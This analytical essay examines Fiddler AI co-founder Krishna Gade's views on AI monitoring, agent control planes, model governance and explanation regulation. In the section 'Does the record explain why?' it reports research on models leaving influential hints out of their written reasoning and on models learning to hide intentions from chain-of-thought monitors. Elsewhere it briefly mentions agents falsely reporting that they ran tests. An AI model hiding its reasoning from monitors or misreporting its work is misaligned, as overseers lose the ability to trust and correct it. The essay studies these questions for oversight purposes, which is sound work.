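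Even a decent detector produces many false alarms when hallucinations are rare. If 500 of 10,000 answers are hallucinated, a detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of good answers would catch 400 bad answers and miss 100. It would also flag 950 good ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be false. A team can tolerate that if a person reviews each flag, but a guardrail that blocks flagged answers automatically would withhold 950 good answers from customers to stop 400 bad ones.

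Buyers therefore need error rates on data like their own, which are harder to find than speeds. *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026) gives Fiddler's figure for the delay its guardrail models add, less than 80 milliseconds, but not their error rate. Gade has become more careful on this point. In a January 2026 post, he and his co-founder Amit Paka wrote that using one language model to judge another suffers from "bias, inconsistency, and prompt sensitivity", and that companies must calibrate and monitor the judge too.

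### Where hallucinations come from

A monitor catches hallucinations after the model has produced them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the causes lie earlier, in how developers train and test models.

The first cause is statistical. In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce likely text, but some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that would let it work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the data contains no errors.

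The second cause is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 30% sure therefore earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance, so developers who tune models to score well end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. The 30% guess then has an expected score of $0.3 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$, which is worse than the zero the model gets for abstaining.

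If this account is right, monitoring doesn't address the cause of the errors. The developer can change the tests, but companies running their own detectors won't alter what the tests reward. Still, a bank that rents a model can't change how it was trained and has to answer its customers now, so Gade's case for monitoring holds as advice to the bank. It is weaker as a claim about what will make language models trustworthy, because better grading could remove many of the errors before they reach a monitor.

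### From watching to controlling

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. In the January 2026 post, Gade and Paka call agents "distributed systems wearing a prompt". One request to an AI travel agent might set off searches, calls to several models and changes to a booking, and any step might fail or return something plausible but wrong.

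If each step of an agent's task succeeds 99% of the time and no step can repair another's mistake, a 20-step task succeeds about 82% of the time. At 200 steps, the success rate would be about 13%. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Announces Fiddler AI Collaboration to Monitor Agent Activity* (2026), the chip maker AMD says that a single request can involve hundreds of operations. Real agents notice and correct some of their errors, so these success rates are too low, but a company that checks only the final answer will struggle to find which step went wrong.

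In the post, Gade also revised his view of visibility, which he had presented for years as the foundation of trust. He and Paka wrote that tracing, the recording of each step an agent takes, "only tells you what happened", and that a company can have perfect records and still leak data or break its own rules. They wanted a "control plane", a layer of software between agents and the systems they use that can block an unsafe action, hide sensitive output or cap spending while the agent is running.

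That improves the argument, and it also describes a larger product. The post announced that Fiddler had raised another $30 million, for a total of $100 million. Its evidence for the harm of going without control is weak. Gade and Paka cite a report that 95% of generative AI pilots fail, but according to the title of the Forbes article they link to, the pilots fail because companies avoid friction, which is a different explanation from a missing control plane.

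On 3 November 2026 the security company CrowdStrike said it had agreed to buy Fiddler. CrowdStrike did not publish the price, but Otto reported that the Wall Street Journal put it at $400 million. CrowdStrike will pay mostly in cash and plans to sell the software as Falcon Observe. The sale had not closed by 17 November, when EconoTimes still described it as proposed. CrowdStrike expected to complete it in the last quarter of its 2027 financial year, which ends in January 2027.

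Gade said of the deal, in a comment quoted by Deutscher, that firms must understand what their agents do, "intervene when they go off course, and explain why". The tools he describes can help with the first two. A log kept by outside software shows which files an agent opened and which payments it made. If an agent reports running a test that isn't in the log, the firm can tell that the report is false. Firms can also intervene without an explanation, since a rule that blocks payments above $1,000 works whatever the agent's reasons were.

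### Does the record explain why?

The third part of Gade's statement is much harder to deliver. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's chief executive, called Fiddler "the flight recorder for every agent", and the comparison also fits Fiddler's limits. A flight recorder preserves evidence, but investigators still have to work out why the aircraft crashed, often using other evidence.

Unlike aircraft, many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this text can leave out what influenced their decisions. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) describes a test in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so an accurate account of its reasoning would mention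 the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, an auditor reading the reasoning would have found an argument for the answer but no mention of the hint.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and a model can easily use a hint in a quiz without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, looked at harder tasks in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. When a model had to reason in writing to do the harmful task, a monitor reading that reasoning could usually detect it. Models could learn to hide their intentions, but only with substantial help, such as detailed instructions written by people or repeated practice against the monitor.

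Written reasoning is therefore worth monitoring, especially for long and difficult tasks, where the agent needs it to do the work. But if the reasoning doesn't mention a motive, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't have it. This is a problem for the stronger claims made around the sale. CrowdStrike (2026) promised that customers would "understand why" an agent acted, and in January Gade had said in Pulse 2.0's *Fiddler* that knowing why agents act separates "mission-critical infrastructure" from mere monitoring tools. Neither offered a test showing that the software identifies the true cause of an agent's action.

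Gade's oldest technique suggests how to test whether an agent's stated reasoning reflects what drove its decision. If an agent approved a refund and cited a customer's email, engineers can rerun the task in a copy of the system with the email removed. Agents vary from run to run, so one repeat isn't enough. But if the agent approves the refund in 18 of 20 runs with the email and 2 of 20 without it, the email made the difference, whatever the agent wrote. The trace makes this test possible because it records the inputs that the engineers need to recreate.

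## Accountability to regulators and the public

A record of what a model or agent did makes a company accountable only if somebody has to read it and can act on it. Gade has a detailed plan for this inside companies, but he has said much less about what governments should do. He has mostly told companies which rules to prepare for, and he doesn't seem to have published a detailed proposal for a law.

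### Five steps for a company

The plan is a form of model governance, meaning an organisation's procedures for recording, reviewing and approving its models. Gade (2024), in *The new 5-step approach to Model Governance for the modern enterprise*, a reprint of an article from 2022, sets it out. For a bank with a loan model, it would work roughly like this:

1. **Map.** The bank enters the model and its training data in a single inventory, with the policies the model must meet. Gade says many teams still keep this list in a spreadsheet.
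2. **Validate.** Software checks the quality of the inputs and tests the model for bias, and staff examine what drives its decisions.
3. **Approve.** A person has to agree before the model goes live, and the bank files the documents behind that decision.
4. **Monitor.** The bank keeps testing the live model and sets alerts for drift, outliers and bias.
5. **Improve.** Staff correct the model as customers, the business or the rules change.

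Gade gave Datacast a slightly different list. He added a record of what each model is for and which features matter most to it, and he wanted the bank to keep records of the discussions behind refusals as well as approvals. The second addition is a good one because, if a model later causes harm, an examiner can see whether somebody objected to it and who overruled them.

The bias test in the second step needs some care, because a model can look fair on race and on sex separately and still treat some combinations badly. Suppose a lender gets 100 applications from each of four groups and approves these numbers:

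| | Men | Women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 70 | 50 | 120 of 200 |
| White applicants | 50 | 70 | 120 of 200 |
| Total | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 240 of 400 |

The lender approves 60% of applicants of each race and each sex. But it approves only 50% of Black women and white men, compared with 70% of Black men and white women. The ratio of those rates is 0.71, and by a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.8 is a warning sign. Gade's process includes this kind of check on combinations of race and sex, which he calls intersectional.

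In the fifth step, he suggests a riskier correction, which is to switch some "population segments" to an alternative model if the main one shows bias. If a lender defined those segments by race or sex, it would be judging applicants by different standards on that basis, which US lending law forbids. Retraining one model for everybody is probably safer.

Gade also argues that governance saves money. He writes that validating a complex model can take 6 to 12 months, that the US financial industry spends about $80 billion a year on model compliance, and that US institutions paid close to $320 billion in regulatory fines between 2008 and 2016. He doesn't say how much of the $320 billion involved models, so the figure can't show what bad model governance costs.

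### The bank guidance behind the plan

Gade derives his steps from American bank supervision. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the risk of relying on faulty or misused models. Gade extends this guidance from banks to any company with important models, such as a recruiter or a hospital, and replaces occasional human reviews with software that checks continuously.

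SR 11-7 was supervisory guidance, though Gade calls it a regulation that banks "were required to comply with". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew that agency's version the same day.

The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps most of the practices in Gade's plan but describes them more loosely:

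| Gade's step | The 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| Map | Keeping an inventory is common industry practice |
| Validate | Reviewers assess the model's design and compare its outputs with real outcomes |
| Approve | Validation generally comes before first use, but a bank with an urgent need may start sooner, with limits |
| Monitor | The frequency depends on the model and on how much is at stake |
| Improve | A bank may adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model that misses its targets |

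A bank will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring this guidance, but examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the 2011 version had no such threshold.

The guidance also gives explainability a smaller role than Gade does. It mentions "interpretability measures" once, alongside benchmarking against other models, as an option that may be more practical for some models than examining their theory. It puts more weight on "effective challenge", criticism from experts who are independent of the developers and have enough standing to force a change. Gade's automatic reports could give these experts better material and save the months he says modelling teams spend writing reports, but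 they can't make the experts independent or give them standing.

Explanation software may itself need some of this scrutiny. The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates, and a tool that computes Shapley values arguably fits that definition. Under the guidance, banks should also validate products they buy, so a bank that relies on Fiddler's attributions has good reason to test them before showing them to an examiner.

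The guidance doesn't cover generative AI or agents, which are now the centre of Gade's business. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for bank examiners issued on 4 November, fills part of that gap. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for AI, taken from an executive order, and doesn't refer to machines that outthink people. According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the framework suggests inventories, named owners, human review and "in-line real time observability". These suggestions closely resemble Gade's own views, but the framework doesn't create enforceable standards either.

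The framework also ranks risks differently from Gade's black-box argument, with explainability as one factor among several. The OCC (2026) tells examiners that a bank may classify a system by what could go wrong and how much authority the bank has given it, rather than by its technical sophistication. A simple rule-based agent that can make payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

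*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state examiners also have new questions, document lists and risk tiers, published by the umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks. Gade's procedure therefore matches fairly well what examiners are likely to ask about, but a bank that skipped parts of it would not automatically be breaking a rule.

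### The law that did not arrive

Gade's strongest claim about regulation is that "explainability is a must-have" in regulated uses such as credit and recruiting, because a company without it would not comply. Fiddler published the remark in a summary of a podcast from around 2021. The company added, in its own words rather than Gade's, that readers could expect regulations like the Algorithmic Accountability Act "in the near future", with compliance duties for any AI application. The show notes for Gade's September 2021 podcast, in which he gave advice to legislators, also referred listeners to the Act.

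Congress has still not passed the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was first introduced in 2019, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy group that supports it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in the Senate in June 2025 and in the House that September. LegiScan's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025) lists the Senate bill as pending in committee, with no action since the day it was introduced. Legisletter's *H.R. 5511* lists 28 cosponsors for the House version, which was also still in committee in May 2026.

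Even if it passed, the Act would not do quite what Gade's "must-have" implies, because most of its requirements concern measuring a system's effects. A company could meet many of them without being able to explain any single decision. Under the 2022 version, as Gade summarizes it, both the companies that make important decisions and those that build the technology would assess the effects of automating those decisions and report some of the results to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC would get 50 more staff and run a public repository where people could find out which decisions companies had automated and how to contest them. The 2025 House bill would apply to companies with more than $50 million in revenue and require them to test their systems before and after launch.

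The same is true of the one recruiting law Gade cites, New York City's requirement for bias audits of AI hiring tools. An audit can compare how often a tool selects men and women without showing why it rejected a particular candidate. "Must-have" therefore seems too strong for what the American rules he cites require in recruiting, though an employer sued for discrimination would want to know what its model was doing.

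Gade's fullest comment on public policy has the same commercial slant as much of his other writing. *AI regulations are here. Are you ready?* (Gade, 2022), an article sponsored by Fiddler, advised companies to concentrate on the European Union's Digital Services Act, then a proposal. Gade expected it to be the strictest such law for the foreseeable future. The act covers online services such as social networks, app stores and marketplaces, so the advice was useful to a company like Facebook but did little to help a bank that wanted to know how to explain a refused loan.

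The article's claim that Fiddler provides "everything you need to comply" can't be right, because by Gade's own account the law also requires platforms to remove illegal content faster, and explaining a model can't do that. He discusses government in the article as a source of rules for companies, and doesn't discuss what agencies should disclose about the AI they use themselves.

### Reasons for a refused loan

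Gade's claim holds up best in credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US federal law, entitles people who are refused credit to specific reasons for the refusal. In the 2022 article, Gade reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had reaffirmed this duty and allowed no exception for models too complicated to understand. Under the OCC's November 2026 framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, using AI does not change a bank's legal obligations, though the AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain.

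However, the duty is to give reasons, and a lender can do that without buying explanation software. If its model is a short formula, staff can see which inputs counted most against the applicant. A lender with a more complicated model needs a technique for extracting reasons, and then has to worry about whether they are the right ones.

A lender can use feature attribution to calculate each input's share of a refusal and list the largest ones in the rejection letter, but the reasons listed can depend on which applicants the borrower is compared with. In Merrick and Taly's loan example, a lender using Shapley values would have no reason to mention income if it compared the rejected borrower with all applicants. It might list income if it used only accepted applicants for the comparison.

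A list of attributions may be acceptable in a letter that only states the reasons for a past decision. But many applicants would presumably read the letter as advice, and the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues implies that improving a listed input might not help them. A lender can reduce that risk by rerunning the model with the listed inputs changed before sending the letter.

FinRegLab, the non-profit that interviewed Gade for its podcast, worked with researchers at Stanford's business school to evaluate how well tools of this kind supply information for three separate duties: telling applicants why a lender refused them, checking for discrimination, and managing model risk. Separating the duties is sensible because a tool that works for one may not work for another. A tool might give the right reasons for every refusal and still fail to show that a lender was refusing one group too often,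 as in the table of approvals above. To answer a regulator, a seller therefore has to say which duty it has tested its software against, not just that the software is explainable.

### Europe's right to an explanation

European law is closer to what Gade had in mind. Evans, Nance and colleagues (2025) write in *Explain Yourself* that EU and UK data protection laws give people a right to an explanation of automated or partly automated decisions that significantly affect them. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds its own right to an explanation.

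When the EU first proposed the AI Act, Fiddler welcomed it in a post titled *EU Mandates Explainability and Monitoring in Proposed GDPR of AI*, and it now markets its software as a way to comply. The company lists Gade as a speaker in an October 2024 webinar, *What the EU AI Act Really Means with Kevin Schawinski*. Schawinski runs another company that sells AI governance software.

A buyer would struggle to check such marketing, because the Act doesn't define a good explanation. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) point out that the Act requires the output of high-risk systems to be interpretable to users, and human overseers not to rely on it too much, but offers little technical guidance on how to achieve either. The eight experts they interviewed complained of vague rules, said that a good explanation depends on who is asking, and wanted separate rules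 for each field. Eight interviews can't show how common these complaints are, but the complaints fit the evidence that explanation methods often give conflicting results. If the law doesn't specify a method, a company could pick the one that makes its model look best.

### Should companies explain decisions or answer for results?

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, opposes explanation mandates. It argues that these mandates reduce the use of valuable AI and that the law should instead hold operators, the companies that deploy a system, responsible for its outcomes.

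Requiring companies to use readable models can lead to more wrong decisions. Suppose a readable model is wrong in 8% of cases and an opaque one in 6%. If a rule forces a company to use the readable model for 100,000 decisions, 2,000 more people get the wrong result. The effect of a real mandate depends on the gap in accuracy, which Rudin's work suggests is often close to zero for loan data, so this objection to mandates is weaker for credit than for, say, medical images.

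Gade accepts that demands for explanation keep some useful AI out of banks. In the governance article, he says that banks' modelling teams can't use promising techniques such as deep neural networks because, without explainability tools, the models won't pass internal review. His answer is that better tools would let banks use these models. I think this is a good answer only if the explanations are accurate. If they aren't, banks would approve opaque models without understanding them any better.

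He could give a better reply, that outcomes are usually measured across groups, which can hide mistakes that affect individuals. Suppose a credit bureau mixes up two people's files, and a lender refuses one of them because of the other's missed payments. Among 10,000 applications, this error would barely change the lender's approval rates or losses, so an audit of outcomes would probably miss it. The applicant has no monitoring dashboard, but if the refusal letter mentions missed payments, they will know at once that something is wrong and can dispute it. Gade's story of the lender that misread $20 as $2,000 involved the same kind of fault, but on a scale large enough for the lender to notice.

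This reply supports a duty to give reasons to people who can contest a decision, but not a general rule that every deployed model must be explainable. For example, nobody needs an individual explanation from a model that forecasts how much cash to put in a branch's machines, because measuring its errors is enough.

Gade and the Center are closer on many other points than their argument over mandates suggests. Most of Gade's five steps would help an operator answer for outcomes: testing a model for unequal results before launch, monitoring it afterwards and naming a person who must fix it. The two would still disagree about the applicant with the mixed-up file, though American credit law already supports Gade's position in that case.
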